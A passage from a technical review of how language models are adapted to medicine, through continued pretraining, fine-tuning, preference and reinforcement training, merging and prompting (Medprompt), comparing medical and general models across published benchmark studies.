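Continued pretraining needs a large collection of medical text, which is scarce in most languages. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* describes how a team at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS built one. A language model labelled about 260,000 German web pages as medical or not. A much smaller program learned from those labels and picked 7.3 million medical pages out of 428 million. Training on these pages works like the original pretraining and can change all the model's parameters.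 But web pages rarely contain answers to user requests, so a model may partly lose its ability to follow instructions, along with other skills that training on medical text does not reinforce.

In supervised fine-tuning, the reference answers often come from a stronger model. For a question *q* with reference answer *o*, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t}\log p(o_t\mid q,\,o_{<t})$$

This is the pretraining loss, summed over the fragments of the answer only. For the man with painful urination, the reference answer might explain the white cells and the empty culture before naming chlamydia, so the model learns the fact, the reasoning and the format together. To save memory, developers often leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of added ones. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *HuatuoGPT-3* that the model learns to imitate its examples. It may do badly on cases unlike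 them, and its answers become less varied.

In preference training, each question comes with two answers and a label for the better one, from a physician or a model judge. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. This can teach qualities that no single reference answer captures, such as how firmly to recommend emergency care. However, the judge may prefer answers that merely sound medical. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* because a judge in their experiments favoured medically trained models well before the models' factual knowledge had caught up.

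Reinforcement learning with checkable answers needs questions and correct results but no worked solutions. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program scores them. Suppose three of eight answers to the urination question reach the correct diagnosis, chlamydia, and earn 1 point, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.375, so the algorithm makes the three correct answers more probable and the five wrong ones less probable, in proportion to their distance from the average. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Because the program checks only the result, faulty reasoning that reaches chlamydia also earns 1 point.

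Chen and colleagues demonstrated the first weakness with an invented drug, "AHA-Medicine", which the reference answers called the most powerful medicine of 2026. A model earned 0.5 for repeating this claim and 1 for recognising that the drug was fictitious. Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model never produced the name on its own. Adding the reference answers to the group of sampled answers barely helped. In supervised fine-tuning, a fragment of text changes the parameters in proportion to $\nabla\log p$, where *p* is the probability that the model gives it. In this mixed form of reinforcement learning, the change is proportional to $p\,\nabla\log p$, so a fragment with a probability of 0.001 has a thousandth of the effect it would have in supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reached a score of 0.5 and stayed there.

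Chen and colleagues' own method gives more weight to such improbable fragments and stops using a reference answer once the model can match it. It reached 1 on the invented drug. With 20,000 medical training samples, it scored 67.2 out of 100 on HealthBench, against 64.5 for supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and 59.8 for reinforcement learning alone. A 27B model trained this way scored 71.4 on a related test, HealthBench Professional, and beat OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6 Astra. A small medical model can therefore outperform a frontier model on open-ended medical replies, although these two models are not a matched pair.

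Merging needs no new data. It combines the parameters of the medically trained model with those of the original, usually to recover the ability to follow instructions. The German team used spherical interpolation:

$$\theta(t)=\frac{\sin((1-t)\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_0+\frac{\sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_1$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original parameters, $\theta_1$ for the medically trained ones and $\Omega$ for the angle between them. Setting *t* = 0 gives the original model, and *t* = 1 gives the medical one. When the angle is small, the result is close to an ordinary weighted average. The team used different values of *t* in different layers. In Doll and colleagues' tests, continued pretraining cut Qwen3 4B's score on German school mathematics problems from 71.2% to 57.9%, and merging brought it back to 72.2%. Qwen3 8B recovered only partly, falling from 78.8% to 72.0%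 after pretraining and rising to 76.2% after merging. Merging can also dilute what the medical training added.

### The first strict test

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) was the first strict test of whether added medical training helps. It compared seven medical language models, from 7B to 70B parameters, with their base models on 13 sets of exam-style questions.

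Jeong and colleagues chose a prompt separately for each model on each question set. They combined 11 prompt formats with 10 sets of three worked examples, tried all 110 combinations on up to 500 practice questions, and used the best one for the test. The formats differed in trivial ways, such as whether the heading "Question" had asterisks or hash marks around it.

To decide whether a difference in accuracy was real, they drew 10,000 new samples from the test questions, each the same size as the original set and allowing repeats, and calculated the gap for each sample. If the middle 95% of these gaps included zero, they counted the result as a tie. The table shows how many question sets each medical model won, tied or lost when the prompt included three worked examples.

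| Medical model | Base model | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Meditron-70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Clinical-Camel-70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 7B | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0 | 1 | 12 |

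On average, the seven medical models beat their base models in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and lost in 38.2%. Only BioMistral won more often than it lost both with and without worked examples, and its absolute accuracy was low. Clinical-Camel has only 11 results because it had been trained on some MedQA questions. Two medical models that also accept images almost always tied with their base models.

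Medical training was usually less harmful than the share of losses suggests. Two of the 7B models account for 22 of the 34 losses, and the other five have 11 wins, 40 ties and 12 losses between them. When Jeong and colleagues forced every model to output just an option letter, losses fell to 14.7% and ties rose to 74.1%, while wins hardly changed. Many of the medical models' losses therefore seem to come from answers that the grading program could not match to an option.

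Medical training may have produced small gains even where the results show a tie. Nine of the 13 question sets have between 100 and 310 questions, and on 100 questions a true gain of five points would usually count as a tie. The results do rule out large, consistent gains.

A less careful comparison of the same models would have favored the medical ones. Jeong and colleagues repeated the analysis with a prompt chosen to suit only the medical model, and counted any higher score as a win. Without worked examples in the prompt, the medical models' share of wins rose from 9.4% to 70.5%. Sometimes the choice of prompt alone reversed the result. With three worked examples, Clinical-Camel went from no wins and four losses to six wins and no losses when both models were given the prompt that suited it.

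In the extended version of the study, Jeong and colleagues added three more medical models and questions about real hospital notes. With worked examples, the medical models won 8 of 30 comparisons on notes, tied 5 and lost 17. Without examples, two of the models based on Llama 2 70B scored about 20 points higher than their base model at finding conditions such as asthma in full-length notes. But the base model had no instruction training, and the two medical models' training material included conversations, so they may simply have learned to answer in the expected form.

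Jeong and colleagues also trained both the medical and the general model in each pair on practice questions for each test. The medical models then led by an average of 1.6 points on exam-style questions and were never significantly worse. On clinical notes, both kinds of model did well, and 90.7% of comparisons were ties. Earlier training on medical articles seems to add little for a team that plans to train a model for one task anyway.

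### Cases the models had probably not seen

Developers may have trained or selected their medical models on the same public exam questions that others later use to test them. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested models on recent multiple-choice cases from two journals, 140 from *JAMA* and 347 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the general model first in each cell.

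| General model | Medical model | *JAMA* cases | *NEJM* cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | OpenBioLLM-8B | 57.1 / 17.9 | 64.3 / 30.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | OpenBioLLM-70B | 65.0 / 66.4 | 74.6 / 74.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | BioMistral-7B | 52.1 / 27.9 | 46.4 / 37.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Med42-70B | 45.7 / 52.9 | 43.5 / 56.5 |

Dorfner and colleagues conclude that medical training often fails to improve performance and may reduce it, especially in small models. But most of the comparisons do not pair a medical model with the exact model it was built from. Jeong and colleagues list plain Llama 3 8B as the base of OpenBioLLM-8B, whereas Dorfner and colleagues compared OpenBioLLM-8B with the version of Llama 3 8B that Meta had also trained to follow instructions. BioMistral was built from an older version of Mistral than the one in the table. Some of the large gaps must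 therefore reflect differences in general training. Formatting problems probably contributed too, since one older medical model, PMC-Llama-7B, scored 2.3% on the *NEJM* cases, far below what guessing would score.

OpenBioLLM-70B matched its base model on the journal cases but did worse on several other tasks. It scored 62.9, against 91.7 for the base model, on recognising that a long, invented patient record did not contain the answer. On assigning exact diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, it scored 7.4 against 19.7. The medical training seems to have preserved the model's medical knowledge better than its ability to work accurately with documents.

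Medical training looks more beneficial in more recent comparisons between medical models and their base models. Five of the six medical models in Medmarks beat their base models, although they also used far more computing time. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, held the prompt and settings fixed and found that MedGemma 4B scored 6.8 percentage points higher than Gemma 3 4B. The advantage depends on the task. In *MedMeta* (2026), MedGemma wrote better conclusions than Gemma when both worked from memory, but the difference disappeared when both received the relevant studies. On some patient records, the general model does better.

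Medical training can also change how a model uses documents. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) tested models on yes-or-no health questions, sometimes with a correct or incorrect web page in the prompt. Meditron3-8B scored only 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on three standard question sets. Given a correct page, it scored 91.1%, compared with 70.0% for the base model. A second medical model, based on Qwen2.5 7B, scored lower than its base model on all three standard sets but 10.9 points higher with a correct page.

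Part of this advantage comes from the general models' poor use of the pages. Llama scored lower with a correct page (70.0%) than with no page (77.9%), and always answering "no" would have scored 73.5%. The 920 test items also cover only 81 different questions. With an incorrect page, Meditron3-8B again beat its base model, but the Qwen-based medical model scored 13 points below its base model, so medical training did not reliably teach the models to reject bad information.

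### Training in German

Most of the medical models in these comparisons were trained on English text, which is plentiful in general pretraining. German medical text is less common, so continued pretraining on it should be more likely to help. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* tested three models on four sets of German medical questions. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

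| Base model | Before training | After continued pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

The two 7B models gained between six and seven points with medical training. Qwen2.5 7B's gap to the general 24B model shrank from 12.9 points to 6.7. Most of the remaining gap was on the German version of MedQA, where the medical Qwen model scored 54.2% and the general 24B model 68.8%. The 24B model gained three points with medical training, a small enough increase that chance may explain part of it.

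A model judge then compared open answers in pairs. Qwen2.5 7B won 9% of comparisons against the general 24B model before medical training and 31% afterwards, but the larger model still won most of the time. The medically trained 24B model lost to its own base model, although it had scored higher on the exam questions. The researchers suspect that their merging method, which they had not adjusted for large models, was partly responsible.

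Medical training also changed the kinds of mistakes the 7B models made. By another model's count, both made fewer false or contradictory statements, but their answers became longer. The medical version of Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, up from 12 before training. Qwen2.5 7B did not have this problem, so language mixing depends on the base model as well as the training method. In a hospital, mixing languages this often would probably outweigh a gain of seven points on exam questions.

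### When the improvements arrive

In November 2026 the same team, Doll and colleagues, tracked how models changed during this training. They trained eight Qwen models on 9.5 billion tokens of the German medical text, using four Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B parameters and four Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B. They saved each model at 18 points during training and merged each saved copy with the original model before testing it.

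At each point they measured accuracy on German medical questions and how often a model judge preferred the new model's open answers to the original's. They then fitted a curve to each series of results:

$$y(x)=y_0+(A-y_0)\left(1-e^{-x/\tau}\right)$$

Here *x* is the number of training tokens, $y_0$ the starting score, *A* the level at which improvement stops and *τ* a measure of how slowly the score reaches that level. A model achieves 90% of its total gain after *τ* ln 10 tokens, or about 2.3*τ*. The median was 1.7 billion tokens for the judge's preferences and 3.5 billion for accuracy. Preferences reached the 90% point first in five of the six models with usable curves for both measures, but with so few models the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06).

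More detailed grades suggest a reason for the delay. The judge's scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped rising early, while its scores for factual accuracy kept improving, most visibly in Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. The mix of words in the answers, which can be measured without a judge, also settled early, after about 1.9 billion tokens. A model that stops training then may sound like a doctor without knowing much more medicine than before. On 180 German HealthBench conversations, scored with physicians' criteria that reward specific content, only Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 0.6B finished above their starting scores. Those two had also gained most clearly on the medical questions.

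Doll and colleagues also compared each trained model with the next larger general model of its family. In the judge's comparisons, where 0.5 would mean equality, medical training raised Qwen2.5 7B's score against the 14B model from 0.26 to 0.46, nearly making up for the difference in size. It raised Qwen2.5 3B's score against the 7B model only from 0.07 to 0.16, which left the smaller model far behind. The larger models had no extra German medical training, so the comparison reflects a realistic choice for a hospital but does not isolate the effect of size.

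On multiple-choice questions, the trained Qwen3 4B and 8B models each reached over 92.5% of the accuracy of the next larger model. This is weak evidence of the training's effect, because Qwen3 8B hardly improved and must already have been close to the 14B model.

The training required a modest amount of computing for an institution with its own machines. Training Qwen2.5 7B took about 31 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, and the 0.5B model took under four. The smaller models improved more per unit of computation, but their final performance was lower.

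### Italian medical exams

The Italian results are less favourable to medical training. In *Generalist large language models in a specialized world*, Buonocore, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models on almost 11,000 previously unpublished questions from exams for medical school entry, medical licensing and entry to specialist training. Model size had by far the strongest relation to accuracy. Models with 5B to 10B parameters averaged 47%, and those above 100B averaged 86%, about the same as the next-largest size group. Llama 3.1 answered 604 of the 966 specialist-entry questions correctly at 8B and 912 at 405B.

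Buonocore and colleagues found no evidence that medical models did better, and they suggest that medical training may be unnecessary for such questions, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on size. Nine of the ten medical models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so their low average partly reflects their size. The closest comparison is between Llama 3.1 8B and three medical models from the Llama family, none of which showed a clear advantage. One of them, Meditron 3 8B, often failed to answer in the required format. Every model had the same plain prompt and a single attempt, and none dates from after August 2024. The study gives good reason not to expect these medical models to help in Italian, but it did not test what training on a large body of Italian medical text would add to a strong model.

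### Why the gains are often small

One explanation is that the general model has already been trained on most of the text used in the medical training. Jeong and colleagues note that nearly all the medical models they tested were trained on PubMed, a database of biomedical articles that common pretraining datasets already include. The German results fit this explanation, since 7B models gained more from text that was probably scarcer in their pretraining data. So do results from the extended study, where, after further training on exam questions, medical versions of Llama 3 beat their base models less often than most medical versions of Llama 2 did, perhaps because Llama 3's pretraining had included more medical text.

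Another explanation is forgetting. Medical training changes the same parameters that hold a model's other skills, so adding knowledge can weaken its ability to follow instructions or work through a long document. OpenBioLLM-70B's results fit this explanation well, as do the mathematics scores that fell after continued pretraining and recovered after merging. Dorfner and colleagues noticed that models with supervised fine-tuning alone seemed to lose less than those with continued pretraining, but they had too few models to be sure. Forgetting could hide a real gain in knowledge, because a correct answer in the wrong form scores nothing.

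Base models also improve quickly, so a newer general model may already be better than a medical model by the time the medical model appears. Jeong and colleagues note that the general Llama 3 8B scored above Meditron-70B, a medical version of Llama 2 with almost nine times as many parameters, on a public medical leaderboard. This explains why medical models rank poorly against current general ones, but not why a medical model might improve only slightly on its own base model.

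An experiment could separate these explanations if it used open models whose pretraining text is public. Researchers would train one copy of a model on medical articles from its pretraining text and another on articles that were new to it. If small gains are mainly due to this overlap, only the new articles should help much. Researchers would also train copies on the same articles mixed with general text. If forgetting is the main problem, these copies should keep their other skills and score higher on medical tasks too. Repeating the experiment on successive generations of base models would show whether the benefit of medical training shrinks, or stays the same while general models improve.

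Doll and colleagues' work comes closest to the last of these tests, because it applied the same method and text to two generations of Qwen models. The judge's preference for the trained Qwen2.5 models levelled off at 0.61 to 0.70, while its preference for the trained Qwen3 models reached only 0.53 to 0.64. Smaller gains would be expected if Qwen3's pretraining had already included more German medical text, although the smallest Qwen3 model had one of the clearest gains in medical knowledge. Alibaba has not published the pretraining text of either generation, so outsiders cannot check this explanation.

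## Training a model for one clinical task

MedGemma and similar models are trained on medicine in general. Task-specific fine-tuning trains a model on labelled examples of the one job it will do, such as patient messages that staff have already sorted by urgency. The model learns from these examples the definition of a correct answer used in a particular hospital or dataset. Even a very large general model lacks that definition unless the prompt explains it.

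Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, asked models which patient descriptions showed a urinary tract infection, defined as white cells in the urine together with urinary symptoms. A 27-year-old man with painful urination and white cells in his urine meets this definition. A model with broad medical knowledge might reason that he more likely has chlamydia and answer no, which is sensible but wrong under the definition. Supervised fine-tuning on 300 examples raised Llama 3 8B's score on this task from 0.63 to 0.98.

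Those scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If a note mentions ten drugs and a model lists eight of them plus eight wrong items, the model's recall is 0.8, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62.

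### Small clinical models in 2023 and since

The best-known early case for small specialised models is *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), by Lehman and colleagues. They tested 12 models, from 220 million to 175 billion parameters, on three tasks that use American hospital records. In the first, a model judges whether a doctor's statement follows from a sentence in a note. In the second, it finds the answer to a question in a radiology report. In the third, it marks the sentences of a discharge summary that call for follow-up, such as an appointment or a laboratory test. In this last dataset, a bare heading such as "Discharge Instructions:" takes the label of the sentence after it, an odd convention that medical knowledge does not help a model guess.

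| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | Trained on the task? | Statements (accuracy) | Radiology (exact match) | Follow-up (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 345M | General | Yes | 0.852 | 0.521 | 0.793 |
| BioClinRoBERTa | 345M | Medical articles and hospital notes | Yes | 0.900 | 0.604 | 0.805 |
| GatorTron | 345M | Mostly hospital notes | Yes | 0.883 | 0.583 | 0.791 |
| T5-XL | 3B | General | Yes | 0.869 | 0.568 | 0.780 |
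| GPT-3 | 175B | Undisclosed | No | 0.805 | 0.362 | 0.154 |

The small clinical models beat GPT-3 on all three tasks, but Lehman and colleagues trained them on each task and only prompted GPT-3. RoBERTa, a small general model, also beat GPT-3 on all three after the same training, so much of the gap comes from task-specific fine-tuning rather than clinical pretraining. BioClinRoBERTa has the same design and size as RoBERTa and used a similar amount of computation in pretraining, but it was pretrained on medical and clinical text. That text added 4.8, 8.3 and 1.2 points on the three tasks. T5-XL, the largest general model that Lehman and colleagues fully trained on the tasks, came within four points of BioClinRoBERTa on each.

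The number of labelled examples mattered too. With only 49 training questions about radiology reports, the small clinical models did worse than GPT-3. But they did better than GPT-3 on follow-up sentences after training on just five discharge summaries. GPT-3's earlier training had included question answering but nothing like the follow-up labels, which may explain the difference.

Lehman and colleagues also estimated when a small clinical model saves enough computation to offset its pretraining. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and using the model takes about two. A 770M clinical model that performs like the 3B general one therefore saves computation on every note, but the hospital has to pretrain it first. They put the break-even point at roughly 40 billion processed tokens, or about two and a half years of notes at University of Florida Health,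 a system with over 1,000 beds, if the model processes each note once.

Later general models have overturned part of this result. The evidence comes from studies that predict what will happen to a patient, and most of them report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one:

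$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(s_{+}>s_{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{+}=s_{-})$$

Here $s_{+}$ is the model's score for the positive case and $s_{-}$ its score for the negative one. A tie counts as half. Suppose a model gives risks of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients who died, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three who survived. The patient who died has the higher risk in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

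*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used hospital notes to predict death in hospital and readmission within 30 days. After training on these tasks, GatorTron scored 0.915 for death and 0.760 for readmission. Without task-specific training, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.976 for death and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.876 for readmission. Even Gemma 3 4B beat the small trained models, so size alone cannot explain the difference. GatorTron may have missed part of each note because it can read only 512 tokens at a time, compared with 160,000 for DeepSeek-R1.

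For tables of measurements, by contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that conventional prediction programs did well when they had plenty of training data, while language models were often better when the programs had only ten patients to learn from. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) also favored locally trained programs.

In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a fairer version of Lehman and colleagues' comparison by training the large models on the task as well. Working at NYU Langone Health, they pretrained a 1B model, Lang1, on internet text and 80 billion tokens of the hospital's own records. They tested it on readmission, death within 30 days, length of stay, coding of additional illnesses and refusal of insurance claims. After all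 the models received the same task-specific fine-tuning, Lang1 beat general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64% to 6.75% in AUROC. This is the strongest evidence here that a small model can beat a much larger one when both are fine-tuned for the task, though Lang1 also had the advantage of pretraining on records from the hospital where most of the tests took place.

Without task-specific training, both general and specialised models did poorly on all of Jiang and colleagues' five tasks except predicting death, with AUROCs between 0.366 and 0.717 on the other four. A note usually makes clear how ill a patient is, whereas an insurer's decision or a discharge date depends partly on local practice. *MedJev* (2026) found a similar difference between severity and hospital operations. A simple program trained on word counts outperformed the untrained language model by 0.045 at predicting stays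 of more than seven days. But while untrained models predicted readmission poorly in Jiang and colleagues' study at NYU, Zhu and colleagues found that they predicted it well. The two teams used notes from different hospitals, so a hospital would need to test models on its own records before relying on either result.

### Extracting terms and filling in forms

The value of labelled examples is clearest when a task has many fine distinctions. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) asked models to find every clinical term in Japanese case reports and assign it to one of 113 categories. The categories separate, for example, a finding in the patient from the same finding in someone else. The comparison, from November 2026, included nine open models and two versions of BERT, an older kind of small language model that labels text instead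 of writing it. All 11 were trained on the same 1,672 sentences. The table gives F1 scores for some of them, with credit for partly matching terms.

| Model | Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTH-BERT (clinical) | BERT base size | Not tested | 0.836 |
| LLM-jp-3.1 | 1.8B | 0.017 | 0.833 |
| LLM-jp-3.1 | 13B | 0.038 | 0.882 |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 0.319 | 0.907 |
| MedGemma | 27B | 0.337 | 0.908 |
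| Llama 3.3 | 70B | 0.273 | 0.914 |
| Med42 (medical) | 70B | 0.136 | 0.911 |

Training made far more difference than size. No untrained model came close to BERT, and gpt-oss-120b, which Han and colleagues tested only without training, scored 0.265. Among trained models, the 13B version of LLM-jp-3.1 beat the 1.8B version by about five points, but size made little difference above 13B, and the 27B models scored within a point of the 70B ones.

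Medical specialisation gave no consistent advantage. After training, the medical model led its general counterpart by 0.007 at 13B and 0.001 at 27B, and trailed by 0.004 at 70B. These differences are much smaller than the gain from training on the labelled sentences, which presumably taught both models in each pair most of what the task required.

The untrained models had trouble mainly with the labels rather than the output format. When Han and colleagues forced the answers into the correct format and allowed only valid labels, the scores of seven of the nine models changed by less than 0.015. The other two models reason before answering, and the restriction disrupted their reasoning. The prompts listed the labels but included no worked examples, which might have conveyed some of the conventions.

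The large models' lead over BERT also depended on how long their answers could be, because a generative model has to write out every term it finds, while BERT only tags them. With answers limited to 900 tokens, all eight trained models of 13B parameters or more fell to between 0.817 and 0.830, below both versions of BERT. The limit cut off the answers to about a fifth of the sentences, which contained half of all the terms. With higher limits, all eight beat BERT. Every main model received the same training, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons of size. However, Han and colleagues tested no frontier model, and published case reports are tidier than ordinary hospital notes.

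In *Synoptic reporting by summarizing cancer pathology reports using large language models*, Rajaganapathy, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) at the Mayo Clinic used 7,774 pathology reports to train models to complete 22 fields of a standard form, such as tumour size and surgical margins. Llama 2 7B's median score for similarity to the pathologists' entries rose from 0.68 to 1.00, the maximum, but average accuracy in manual checks was 77%. Smaller models gained less from the same training, so the benefit of task-specific fine-tuning depended on model size in this study. Rajaganapathy and colleagues did not test a frontier model, and they note that using ChatGPT would have meant sharing the reports with OpenAI.

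### Sorting messages and choosing a training method

A model trained for one narrow task can be very small. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted messages to a Chinese hospital's online service into eight kinds of request, which they had derived from the hospital's own messages. These included prescription renewals and questions about test results. MacBERT, with 0.1B parameters, reached an F1 of 0.680 after training on labelled messages and took about 6 milliseconds per message. Without such training or worked examples, the general model Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.585 and the medical model HuatuoGPT-II 7B scored 0.595.

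Labelled examples alone were not enough. A conventional program trained on word counts from the same messages scored only 0.393, well below the language models that had not been trained for the task. MacBERT had also been pretrained, so it could recognise the same request in different words.

The small model's lead grew on 497 messages from a nationwide platform, where it scored 0.582 and the two larger models scored about 0.39. Random guessing among eight categories would score far lower than 0.39, although Xu and colleagues call the larger models' result close to random guessing. The comparison supports using a small model trained for this task over a 7B model that was not. It is weak evidence against larger models in general, because Xu and colleagues did not train the larger models for the task or test a frontier model.

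Developers who do train a model must choose a method, and Savage and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the task. They first applied supervised fine-tuning and then added direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. *π* is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the model assigned to it before this stage. The function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Each cell below gives the scores before training, after supervised fine-tuning and after the added preference training.

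| Task | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising urinary infection (F1) | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| MedQA questions without options (accuracy) | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summarising a discharge note (1 to 5) | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Doctor or assistant should reply (F1) | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
| Message is urgent (F1) | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

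Supervised fine-tuning was enough for the infection task, which follows a clear rule. Preference training brought a large further gain on the task of deciding who should answer a patient's message, but it took two to four times as much computing time. (The paper gives both 0.52 and 0.58 for Mistral on that task.) Savage and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning strengthens simple word associations, while contrasting good and bad answers helps a model learn subtler patterns. This explanation is plausible but untested. With only two possible labels, the rejected answer adds no information, so any benefit must come from how the training uses it.

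The summary scores are the least reliable because GPT-4 both wrote the reference summaries and graded the results. Savage and colleagues did not include larger models in their comparison, so their study helps a hospital decide how to train a small model but not whether a larger one would do better without training.

### Medical training against size for images and summaries

Some medical models beat general models of the same size or larger without having been trained on the exact task. *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on retinal photographs from ten public datasets. The models had to detect diabetic eye disease, decide whether it was serious enough for referral, and recognise signs of glaucoma. At 27B parameters, Google's medical training raised the mean AUROC from 0.648 for Gemma 3 to 0.777 for MedGemma. MedGemma 27B did no better than MedGemma 4B.

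This is a matched pair, so the comparison of medical training is fair. The evidence on size is narrower. Restrepo and colleagues did not test Gemma 3 4B, so a general model might still benefit from more parameters. They also did not test any frontier language models.

Restrepo and colleagues also trained six models that read both images and text directly on the detection tasks, using two Brazilian datasets. On new images from the same dataset, accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points, but AUROC rose by only 0.004, which could be due to chance. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the images, while accuracy also depends on the threshold for answering yes. The training seems to have shifted that threshold without making the models much better at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones. It was fairly light, with a single pass through the data. When they trained the two 27B models on all three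 tasks together, AUROC on the same dataset did improve.

Restrepo and colleagues tested a much simpler use of labels. They took general image models that produce no text, left their parameters unchanged and trained a small classifier on each dataset's labels. This approach averaged an AUROC of 0.828 across the three tasks, compared with 0.803 for the medical language models without such training. The gap was wider on glaucoma, at 0.742 compared with 0.656. A hospital that needs only a yes or no about an image may not need a language model.

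Summaries are harder to score because there is no single correct answer. Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, asked physicians to compare answers without knowing which model had written them. The test used 500 newly written cases to avoid material the models might have seen in training. For summaries of clinical text, the physicians preferred an 8B medical model to GPT-4o on factual accuracy in 47% of comparisons and GPT-4o in 25%. The 8B model also led on clinical relevance (48% to 25%) and conciseness (42% to 25%). Its lead in accuracy was smaller for extracting information from notes (35% to 24%). On open medical questions without an accompanying document, it did not beat GPT-4o on relevance. The 8B model's training had included summarising and question answering, so the results reflect training on these tasks as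 well as medical knowledge.

Kocaman and colleagues work for John Snow Labs, which makes the 8B model. Their paper describes the physicians as externally hired in one place and as company employees in another. Blinding reduces the risk of bias, but reviewers can still learn to recognise a model's style. GPT-4o had no extra training for these tasks and dates from May 2024, so it is unclear how the 8B model would compare with a tuned general model or a frontier model from late 2026.

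## Prompt engineering and multi-step prompting systems

A developer can also use labelled examples without training on them, by putting a few in the prompt. The model then tends to copy their format and reasoning. In late 2023, an elaborate version of this method produced the best scores on medical exams, ahead of models with medical fine-tuning.

### Medprompt

The strongest medical model at the time was Med-PaLM 2, which Google had made by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tried to beat it with OpenAI's general model GPT-4 by changing only the prompts. Their method, Medprompt, starts from questions with known answers, such as the training part of MedQA. It prepares each of these questions once:

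1. An embedding model converts the question into a vector (a list of numbers), so that questions with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer.
3. If the answer is right, the program stores the question, its vector, the reasoning and the answer. If the answer is wrong, the program discards the question.

It then handles every new question in four steps:

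1. The program finds the five stored questions whose vectors are most similar to the vector of the new one.
2. It puts those five into the prompt, with GPT-4's reasoning and answers, and adds the new question at the end.
3. It shuffles the answer options, and GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer. This happens five times, with a new shuffle each time.
4. The most common of the five answers becomes the final answer.

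The measure of similarity between two vectors *v* and *w* is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

$$\text{sim}(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

For the man with painful urination, the five examples might be other patients with urethral infections, each with an explanation of what a negative culture rules out. Shuffling the answer options counters GPT-4's slight bias towards certain positions in the list. If chlamydia comes first in one run and third in the next, the bias cannot favour the same wrong answer in every run.

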